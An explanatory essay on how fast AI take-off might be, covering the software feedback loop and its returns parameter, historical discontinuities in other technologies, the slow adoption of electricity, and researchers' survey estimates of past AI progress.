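# How fast AI has progressed: evidence from history and interviews, and its use in take-off forecasts

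## What take-off means and what evidence bears on its speed

Take-off is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems go from about human-level ability at research to far beyond it. The shorter this period, the faster the take-off. The speed matters because a take-off of a few months would give governments, companies and safety researchers far less time to respond to each new generation of systems than one of twenty years.

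Nobody has observed a take-off, so forecasters rely on indirect evidence. Some make trend forecasts by fitting a curve to past measurements, such as test scores or the computing needed to train a model, and extending it. Others draw on qualitative evidence: the history of other technologies, interviews with researchers, and personal judgements, including numerical estimates based on impressions rather than measurements. Many forecasts combine the two approaches.

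### Two ways to measure the speed

Calendar time is the obvious measure of take-off speed. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a take-off slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Applying these categories requires defining when take-off starts and ends. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the future of AI, lists the categories and points out that people are usually vague about what would count as take-off having happened.

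In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) measured take-off from a superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence. They defined the first as an AI that does the coding work of the best human engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies, and the second as an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Their median for the gap was about one year, assuming no growth in the computing used for training, and their 80% interval ran from three months to more than seventy years. They guessed how long human researchers alone would need for each of three stages (medians of roughly 4, 19 and 95 years), then shortened those times by how much they thought AI would speed up the work, from 5 times at the first milestone to 2,000 times at the last. In a note added in December 2025, they acknowledged that the forecast relies heavily on intuition. It includes a simulation,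 but the inputs are mostly qualitative evidence.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, proposed an economic test that needs no agreement about milestones. Take-off is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires 19% annual growth, so even a "slow" take-off would be unlike anything in economic history. Christiano still expected one, because he thought somebody would build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI before anybody built the more powerful one, and that the worse version would already transform the economy.

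Perfectly smooth progress can fail this test. The online discussion *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple case in which AI substitutes perfectly for human workers, so that world output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Four years before that, AI output was about 1% of human output, so AI alone has almost doubled the total since then, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. The take-off counts as slow. If AI output instead grows at a steady tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. The economy has grown by perhaps a quarter over the previous four years, so this take-off counts as fast.

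AI research could also advance rapidly while the economy barely changes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI's own algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Because narrow capabilities alone can accelerate research, calendar time between research milestones measures take-off more directly than Christiano's test, which is better read as a measure of take-off's effects.

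### The feedback loop

The main reason to expect a short take-off comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that the process has to repeat, with each machine designing the next, a step Good left implicit.

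Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky recast Good's argument as a question about how much more ability comes from reinvesting a given amount of ability in the search for improvements. Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using formal models, which show that even if AI does all AI research, an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or a scarce input slows the feedback loop.

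Most current discussion concerns a narrower loop than Good's, one that runs through software alone. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe AI systems doing research that produces better algorithms, data and code. The company can then run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, almost at once on the chips it already has. Better chip designs feed back much more slowly because the chips have to be manufactured. The workforce in this loop would be large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer could already run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

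### The condition on which forecasts turn

If AI does all the research and the hardware is fixed, whether the software loop speeds up or fades depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research (all the research done so far).

To double cumulative research, the AI workforce must do as much research as has ever been done, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. But the last doubling also made the software 2^r times as efficient, so the same chips now support 2^r times as much AI labour. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^r times as long as the one before. The doublings speed up if r is above 1, come at equal intervals if r is exactly 1, and slow down if r is below 1.

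The table shows r = 1.5 and r = 0.7. In both cases the first doubling takes 12 months, a round number chosen for illustration.

| Doubling of research | r = 1.5: months it takes | r = 1.5: software efficiency afterwards | r = 0.7: months it takes | r = 0.7: software efficiency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 2.8× | 12.0 | 1.6× |
| Second | 8.5 | 8× | 14.8 | 2.6× |
| Third | 6.0 | 23× | 18.2 | 4.3× |
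| Fourth | 4.2 | 64× | 22.4 | 7.0× |
| Fifth | 3.0 | 181× | 27.6 | 11× |
| Total | 33.7 | | 94.9 | |

With r = 1.5, five doublings take under three years and make software 181 times as efficient. With r = 0.7, they take almost eight years and make it 11 times as efficient, and progress keeps slowing. If the r = 1.5 column continued forever, its months would add up to 41, and the formula would then give infinite efficiency, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and nobody knows how far off those limits are.

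The calculation assumes that humans contribute nothing, that software twice as efficient yields twice the research labour, and that twice the labour finishes a job in half the time, with no duplicated effort. It also assumes that r stays constant and that no experiment or training run sets a minimum time. The last assumption looks especially doubtful because, according to Chan and colleagues, a single large training run can take three months or more, which is as long as the entire fifth doubling in the fast case.

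Their own calculation uses a slightly more detailed equation, in which r is the return to adding researchers at a given moment divided by the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Averaging published estimates gives 1.40 for the return and 1.01 for the rate, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

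All of this assumes that AI does the whole job. While humans still do part of it, the feedback loop is weaker, because a better model raises research output only through the tasks it helps with. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on a capability index (a single score that combines many tests) raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. This estimate is based on engineers' reports that AI made them four times as productive, which the economists think is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

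### What past progress can say about r

Forecasters use the past speed of progress in two ways. The first is to estimate r. Cunningham and colleagues show that, when progress is steady, one can do this by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same years. The second is to choose a starting rate, which past speed suggests and which scales all the later durations. If the 12 months in the table were halved, every other duration would halve too.

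Estimates of past software progress vary too widely to settle whether growth would be steady or explosive. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that range from a gain of 1.5 times a year, for small models in the initial stage of training on large bodies of text, to tenfold a year for the whole development process. In their own calculation, they use a threefold yearly gain, another estimate for the initial stage, and assume that research effort also tripled each year. This gives a return of exactly 1, the threshold above which growth becomes explosive. With the tenfold figure, the same formula gives a return of about 2.1, so changing that one input moves the forecast from steady growth to an explosion.

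The estimates of r are also statistically uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, which would support the explosion hypothesis, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one of them down to 0.38.

The deeper problem, which more data of the same kind would not solve, is that computing power grew throughout the period. Some software advances help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains to models trained with a lot of computing power and small gains to the rest. Because software improved while computing power grew, estimates based on this period may count as software progress some gains that needed the extra chips. In that case, r on fixed hardware would be lower than estimated. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms help only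 up to a ceiling set by the available computing power. In that example, capabilities would stagnate if computing power stopped growing, however good the algorithms became. In the other direction, most estimates leave out improvements made after the initial stage of training, and including them would raise r.

The starting rate has a similar weakness. Human researchers with a growing supply of chips produced the past rates, while a take-off would begin with an enormous AI workforce and, in the software-only case, a fixed supply of chips. The past rate is a reasonable starting point, but progress in the first months of a take-off could be much faster or slower.

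### Three questions, and the terms they need

Forecasts often run together three questions that should be kept separate, since a good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others: how fast progress has been, what caused it, and whether it will continue. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of the AI company Anthropic that addressed all three. It measured the speed of progress and gave an error range. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration to the use of AI, but warned that this number is very uncertain. It saw no major obstacle to continued progress in the next twelve months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the work.

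Measurements are most useful for the first question. Interviews can help with the second, since the people who did the work may know whether an advance came from a new idea or from more computing. Histories of other technologies help mainly with the third, by showing how often steady trends broke. At an expert workshop in July 2025, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau. It also warned that new data might not resolve the dispute, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

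Some of the confusion is about words, especially "speed-up." An individual speed-up is how many times more work a person does with AI than without it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated theirs at about 12 on average.

A progress speed-up refers to how much faster AI models improve, rather than to the people who build them, and the term has two senses. The first compares the present with a stated earlier period. For example, The Indian Express reports that test scores for Anthropic's models have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The second compares progress with AI's help to progress without it. If a lab achieves in one week what would have taken it five weeks without AI, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the speed-up at 5. The two senses can give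 different numbers for the same lab. A lab that hires heavily but doesn't use AI may improve faster than last year, yet its speed-up from AI is exactly 1. A lab that needs AI's help just to keep its old pace as ideas get harder to find shows no speed-up over the past, although it would have slowed without AI.

A bottleneck is an input that limits progress however fast the rest of the work becomes. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of AI research about 100 times faster but research as a whole only 5 times faster, because researchers would still have to decide what to try next and wait for experiments to run. If work other than coding accounts for a fifth of the original total time, even instant coding cannot make research more than five times as fast.

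## Sudden breaks in the history of other technologies

A trend forecast assumes that the trend will hold. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined how often technological trends have broken, using historical data on 37 of them (38 in its final tally), from the height of the tallest building to the error rate of image-recognition software. It looked for discontinuities, or jumps, which are single advances worth many years of progress at the earlier rate.

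### Turning a jump into years

The researchers started with inventions that seemed promising candidates for a sudden break, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. They found these through their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered bounties. For each candidate, they chose a measure with a usable historical record, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. At each point in the record, they judged whether past progress looked linear or exponential and extended that trend.

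In the study's example of converting a jump into years, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new device now raises it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the calculation uses doublings instead of units. AI Impacts called discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large.

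If the earlier data are noisy or sparse, even a large jump may be an ordinary fluctuation, so the researchers called a jump "robust" only if they judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reported ten events that produced robust jumps of more than a century, from the Pyramid of Djoser in about 2650 BC to a new superconducting material in 1987. Five more events produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 departed from the extended trend by at least ten years, and often by a hundred, but these departures were not remarkable because the trends were too unclear. Grace warned that some of the data were unreliable, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three robust events.

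### Nuclear weapons, an Atlantic flight and an oversized ship

The largest of these jumps came from a new physical effect. Engineers rate an explosive by how much TNT would do the same job. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from a rating of roughly 0.5 to 2, and in 1945 nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. The earlier rating doubled about every 500 years, so at that rate the roughly eleven doublings from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts, using the detailed record, estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. If we assume linear growth instead, the same rounded figures give three million years.

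Extrapolating from gunpowder and TNT would not have predicted the atomic bomb, because the bomb released energy from atomic nuclei instead of chemical bonds. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, and by the time anyone understood that a weapon was possible, it was already worth an enormous effort. The United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A chain reaction also needs a minimum mass of material, which made it hard to start with small, weak bombs and improve them gradually. But AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons gave more explosive power per dollar than earlier explosives, though its evidence on cost was weak.

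In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in a modified bomber. They took around 16 hours, travelling at about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. Liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years, and on the study's measure of how quickly a military payload could cross the ocean, the flight was equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. The flight needed no new physics. Aircraft had been improving step by step since 1903, but none of the gains counted towards the Atlantic record until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' first aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liner averaged in 1909. Even with enough range to cross, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

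A forecaster who tracked the speed and range of aircraft separately could have predicted this jump. Grace makes the same point about the first intercontinental missile. A rocket that coasts for most of its flight has to travel extremely fast to cover an intercontinental distance. Something similar could happen in AI if reliability improved steadily for years but made little difference to research until a system could finish a whole project unaided.

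The third case is the *Great Eastern*, a steamship that the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed and that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships for comparison. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of the warships had followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens so fast that it reaches infinity on a definite date, here in the late 1860s. The ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. The Navy's own record contains eleven jumps in tonnage and six in displacement relative to the usual curves, but no jumps of more than ten years relative to the hyperbola.

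The hyperbola rules out large jumps near its end. If it predicts ships of unlimited size in a dozen years, no ship can be more than a dozen years ahead of the trend. Whether the *Great Eastern* broke a trend therefore depends on which curve one thinks ship size was following. The measurements before 1858 fitted the hyperbola better, but later ships did not. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years, and the *Great Eastern* itself ran at a loss for years with its holds never full.

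Take-off forecasters face the same choice of curve. The r = 1.5 example above looks like a series of jumps to someone who expected steady exponential growth, but not to someone who expected the accelerating curve. A fast take-off therefore doesn't require a discontinuity. The AI Futures Project, the group behind Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, states in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to critics, that its model contains no discontinuities, only continuous curves that rise very quickly. The *Great Eastern* also shows the risk of extending such a curve, since ships stopped following theirs at about the point where it became extraordinary.

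### Why the counts are not a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one robust jump of more than a century. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain such a jump, so 32% is not a sound estimate of the chance of one in AI. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound on the frequency of jumps in similar trends. Even that bound is uncertain, because the group studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

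An invention's reputation seems to be a poor guide to whether its development included a sudden jump. In the online discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a commenter from the AI Impacts side noted that the group had investigated eight of the technologies listed there, nearly all of them marked as plausible big jumps, and had found discontinuities in three. The commenter added that even three in eight overstates the rate for a single trend, because a broad category such as robotics contains many trends and needs only one jump to count.

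The study's rates also don't translate into a usable probability. On average, each trend had 0.001 large robust jumps a year, which would imply about a 1% chance of one in a decade. But 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, so a measure with fifty new records in a decade would have about an even chance of one. The estimates differ so much because some of the histories cover centuries with only a few records, whereas AI developers set new records every few months.

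Measuring jumps in years of progress causes a further problem, because a year of progress is a much bigger step in a fast-moving field than in a slow one. If software efficiency triples every year, as one estimate in the previous section has it, a ten-year jump would be a sudden 59,000-fold gain. A jump in AI could be large enough to make every forecast wrong and still fall far short of the study's lowest threshold.

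For this reason, the two AI cases in the study are weak evidence for smooth progress. The rating of the best chess program never jumped more than ten years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018, and Grace found the trend so smooth that a point four years ahead of it, in 2008, stood out. AlexNet, a neural network that greatly improved image labelling in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, but that trend was based on two earlier years of competition results.

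The type of measure may be more informative than the total number of jumps. AI Impacts separated features, which are good to have but not the main point of the work, from performance, which is closer to that point. The table includes jumps that were not robust.

| Type of measure | Trends studied | With a jump of over 10 years | With a jump of over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
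| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance, such as cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 1 |

A rich enthusiast can pay for an exceptionally large ship, but a sudden improvement is harder to achieve in something that a whole industry is already trying to improve. AI test scores look more like the trends in the performance row, which favours smooth progress. But six trends are a small sample, and even if they were chosen at random, finding no century-long jump among them would be compatible with such jumps occurring in almost 40% of all performance trends.

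Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied cost data for 53 technologies more systematically. They modelled each technology's cost as an exponential trend with random shocks, so that every year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount plus a random one. Their method estimates how large a forecast's error is likely to be at each distance into the future. This is more useful to a trend forecaster than a count of famous breaks, though it still assumes that the underlying rate does not change.

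By Grace's quick count, 15 of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The airspeed record rose by 16 miles an hour per year before the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, broke it in 1956, and by 129 afterwards. Growth in the record temperature for superconductors went from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees per year with the 1987 superconductor. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles an hour per year before jet-propelled cars and by 164 afterwards, yet no jump amounted to more than ten years of progress when measured against a straight line through the whole record.

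These changes in rate bear more directly on take-off than the jumps do, because take-off is itself a change in rate. They make it hard to argue that progress in a field never speeds up tenfold. The link between jumps and faster progress is less certain. Grace said that it needed checking, and the method may create part of it, because when records are years apart, the first one on a steeper path will look like a jump from the old path. Faster progress also doesn't have to last. Egyptian builders went from the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser to one of 146.5 metres in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

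### Electricity and the case for slow change

A record-breaking invention may do very little at first. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, increased the speed of sending a short message by as much as 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. The public lost confidence, and the next working cable came eight years later.

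Delays of this kind are central to a rival argument from history in *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), which holds that AI's transformative effects will take decades to arrive, as electricity's did. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods, the building of applications, and adoption, and expect each to move at its own pace. A review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, gives the example of a language model, a legal research tool built on it, and the law firms that then have to adopt the tool. In an interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly, one of the two authors added a last and slowest step, in which whole industries, and sometimes laws, adapt.

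Electricity fits this description well. According to History News Network, light bulbs were on sale by 1879 and power stations were running in London and New York by 1881. But the economic historian Paul David (1990) found that only 3% of American homes had electric lighting in 1899, and that productivity growth slowed in Britain and the United States between 1890 and 1913. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe a "productivity pause" of about three decades in America.

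The gains from electricity came slowly, largely because factories had been built for steam. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove every machine through belts, so owners built several floors around it. When they first replaced that engine with an electric one, they gained almost nothing. The large gains came when they gave machines their own motors and laid out new single-storey buildings around the flow of work. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, electric lighting and motors reached 50% of their potential users only in the 1920s. The economist Paul David argues that adoption was slow because it didn't pay to scrap old factories that still worked.

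Steam was also slow to raise productivity. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains came only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to have much effect on overall productivity.

Like AI Impacts' list, these examples are a biased selection, but in the opposite direction, because people pick electrification for its famous delay. The economist Paul Krugman would give as much weight to the great boom after the Second World War, which no radical new technology drove, and to the information technology boom, which faded disappointingly early. Productivity has not followed a standard timetable after big inventions.

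Narayanan and Kapoor also offer evidence from AI itself. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They cite safety as a major reason. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Although 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

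The AI Futures Project replies that hospitals and courts are among the most cautious users, and that the boldest users will set the pace. It cites surveys in which 62% of programmers already used AI for coding and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Such surveys count people who use AI at all, so they don't address the point about working hours. The group's better argument is that a take-off depends on adoption by AI companies, which face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone, already use their latest models in their own work and have no old factories to replace.

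Even if this argument is right, much of the evidence from the history of electricity still stands. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the time between an invention and its effects on the economy. They say their case for slow effects holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, so one can accept it and still expect a take-off lasting months. Their evidence is therefore relevant to Christiano's test, which depends on world output doubling, but much less relevant to the time between research milestones.

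The two sides disagree more deeply about whether very capable AI could also shorten the adoption stage. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the limits on AI's power lie largely outside the AI systems, so self-improvement cannot remove them. The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligent system to help its owners overcome such limits, for instance by influencing bureaucracies. Electricity and steam could not do this, so their histories cannot settle the disagreement.

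Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the need for real-world testing can slow invention itself. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars needed more than two decades because each improvement had to prove itself on real roads before developers could safely gather more data. The AI Futures Project answers that the delay reflects how inefficiently present systems learn from data, not a fixed speed limit, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months. AI research falls between the two cases. It resembles chess in that a failed experiment with a new training method rarely endangers anyone, but a large training run can take three months, which is too long to repeat thousands of times as AlphaZero did with chess games.

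## Researchers' own estimates of past progress, 2011 to 2023

AI researchers have watched their field progress, so their impressions of its pace may be better evidence about take-off than the histories of ships and electricity. The economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, began collecting these impressions at a conference in 2012. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he asked people with twenty years in a subfield what share of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability it had covered in that time, and whether progress had noticeably accelerated.

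Hanson's own answer, for the parts of AI that use probability, was 5–10% with no acceleration, and the first few colleagues roughly agreed. Over the next five years he added people he met at talks, workshops and private events, about fifteen in all. He wanted them to judge each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can define an area in which progress has been great. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers, including these:

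| Year | Respondent | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticed |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticed |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not reported |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower |
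| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last five years only |

Of the nine people whose views on pace were recorded, four said progress had sped up. Three of those four answered in 2015 or 2016 and said the acceleration had happened in the previous two to five years. That timing fits the rise of neural networks after AlexNet's success in 2012, a rise the earliest respondents could hardly have taken into account.

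### From 5% to four centuries

Hanson concluded that at current rates AI probably had at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries. At a constant rate, a field that covers 5% of the distance in 20 years needs 20 / 0.05 = 400 years in total, so 380 remain. The remaining time would be 1,980 years at 1%, 180 years at 10%, and 80 years at 20%. Small differences between rough guesses can therefore change the estimate by centuries.

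AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied this division to all of Hanson's answers and subtracted the years that had passed by 2020. The median time remaining was 372 years, which puts human-level AI in 2392. An answer of 5% given in 2012 produces the same figure (400 − 20 − 8).

A larger survey, from 2016, gave a very different date. It asked machine learning researchers which area they had worked in longest, for how long, and what fraction of the distance to "roughly human level abilities" the area had covered since they started. The median of 107 answers implied that human-level abilities were only 36 years away from 2020. Experience explains part of the gap. Answers from researchers with less than ten years in their area implied 24 years, those from researchers with at least ten implied 86, and those from researchers with at least twenty implied 142, though only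 eight people were in that last group. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, so researchers with long careers are averaging over many slow years, or that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen.

Before that survey, Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, asked why researchers who were asked directly for a date said thirty or forty years, when the answers Hanson collected implied far longer. One possible explanation was that people are too optimistic about when their own projects will finish, and that extrapolating from the past corrects this. The 2016 results count against that explanation, because the median respondent, when asked directly, gave a date of 2056, the same date that the division produced. Hanson's choice of respondents now looks like the more important cause. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker, cited "people Robin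 Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" as an example of a sample chosen without objective criteria.

### Why the division misleads

The method depends on experts knowing how far away human-level ability is, and people in neighbouring fields disagreed widely about that. Kautz and another respondent, Boi Faltings, said that programs for constraint satisfaction, which find values that meet a set of conditions, had already reached or passed human level twenty years earlier. Rossi, working on the closely related problem of constraint reasoning, said 10%. They may have had different tasks in mind, but Hanson's question let them choose the task.

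Even an expert who knows how far the field is from human-level ability has to choose a scale for measuring progress. Suppose a system's ability doubles every two years and, after 20 years of work, has reached a sixteenth of the human level. At that pace it will reach the human level after four more doublings, which take eight years. An expert who measures ability directly would say that the field has covered about 6% of the distance, and dividing 20 years by that fraction implies another 300 years of work. An expert who counts doublings would say that the field has completed 10 out of 14, or 71%. Grace suggested that some respondents might have reported a small fraction while expecting steady exponential growth, and might not have called that growth acceleration.

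A constant rate was also a doubtful assumption because the inputs to research were growing fast. The price of computing had been falling about tenfold every 7.7 years, so the same money bought about 400 times as much computing at the end of Hanson's twenty years as at the start. Another 372 years at that pace would make computing 10^48 times cheaper, far beyond any physical limit. If human-level AI is possible with the computing that physics allows, the later stages must need much less additional computing than a straight-line extrapolation implies. This objection is weaker if missing ideas, rather than computing, were holding the field back.

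Finally, AI Impacts had to assume that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. If a general system needs every subfield, it will arrive only when the slowest one reaches human level, which would take even longer than the centuries Hanson estimated. But one successful method may serve many subfields at once. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* points out that a few very successful methods could automate all tasks while most other methods remain far from human level. Language models have followed this pattern. They now translate, summarise and answer questions, which were separate research areas, and they also write software.

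The best demonstration Hanson saw at the 2012 conference was a system that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 27% of its video-sentence pairs as true. Cardie's estimate of 20% in twenty years was the fastest rate anyone reported for a field still short of human level. At that rate, language processing would have reached human ability in about 2093. At Kautz's 10%, it would have taken until 2196. By late 2026, more than a billion people were using AI, and AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. No system yet does every human task better and more cheaply, but the extrapolated dates for language were wrong by many decades.

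The respondents may still have judged the past correctly. Language processing could have covered only 10% or 20% of the distance by then, with the rest going much faster. A forecaster can accept their estimates of past progress without assuming that future progress can be no faster.

### Kruel's interviews and the record of older forecasts

While Hanson was collecting answers that implied human-level AI was centuries away, Alexander Kruel, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, was collecting much earlier dates. For his *Interview series on risks from AI*, which began in 2011, Kruel emailed experts questions that included the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* reports that 20 of the 37 interviewees gave all three dates, and the medians were 2025, 2035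 and 2070. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a 50% chance by 2028, a forecast he told TIME he had first made about a decade earlier.

Those medians exclude people who gave no date. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, David Plaisted and Hector Levesque said they had no idea when human-level AI would arrive, and Peter Bentley objected that the term was largely meaningless. If doubters were more likely to refuse a date, the medians are too early. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of the field, gave dates of 2030, 2050 and 2100, but only after redefining "human-level" as the ability to do about 80% of human jobs.

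Kruel also asked how likely a human-level AI was to modify itself into a vastly superhuman one within hours, within days or in under five years. Nilsson answered 5%, 50% and 90% respectively. Bentley said it would not happen and called the question silly. Plaisted considered it a far-out possibility because the machine would have to build or alter hardware. Levesque thought the chances were good because such a system could quickly learn what humans already know, but that would not by itself take it far beyond them. These answers differ so much that an average would be of little use for estimating the speed of take-off.

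Kruel's interviews also supply a large part of the record of past forecasts. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) sorted 65 individual forecasts by source. Kruel's interviewees made 23 of them, a close-knit group of futurists from 1990s mailing lists made 18, and the earliest AI scientists made 5. Together these make up about 70% of the total. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had collected the forecasts. One of the 1990s futurists had co-founded the institute, which had also created LessWrong, so searchers with other contacts might have found a different set.

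The evidence that past AI forecasts were too optimistic is weaker than often claimed, and so is the case for discounting today's forecasts on that basis. Muehlhauser did find overoptimism between 1956 and 1973. I. J. Good, for example, guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 had moved his estimate for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. But some of the most quoted examples are unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied having said so. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected adult human-level computing systems within twenty years, and 42% thought they would take more than fifty. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which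 were programs for narrow commercial tasks. The collection contains only three forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992.

Muehlhauser also quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon, who gave the opposite warning in 1963. Shannon thought that most predictions are far too conservative because people tend to extend the past in a straight line, while science and technology tend to grow exponentially. Hanson's division is open to this criticism.

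### Large surveys on pace and dates

Grace and colleagues surveyed a much wider group, researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents (17% of those contacted) and the 2023 survey had 2,778 (15%). Both repeated most of the 2016 questions, including one on whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of the respondent's time in an area. A majority chose the second half in each survey (67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023), while 10%, 18% and 17% chose the first.

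Respondents agreed on the direction of change, but their answers don't show its size. Someone who thought progress had become 10% faster would have ticked the same box as someone who thought its speed had tripled. The median respondent had also spent only five years in the area, so the typical comparison was between two periods of about two and a half years, and the more recent one was fresher in memory. Researchers may also choose areas that are about to do well.

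The surveys also asked what had caused progress, by having respondents imagine the past decade with only half as much of each of five inputs, such as research effort, funding and better algorithms. Respondents thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most. But Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question, because unusually many answered that halving an input would have made no difference or prevented all progress.

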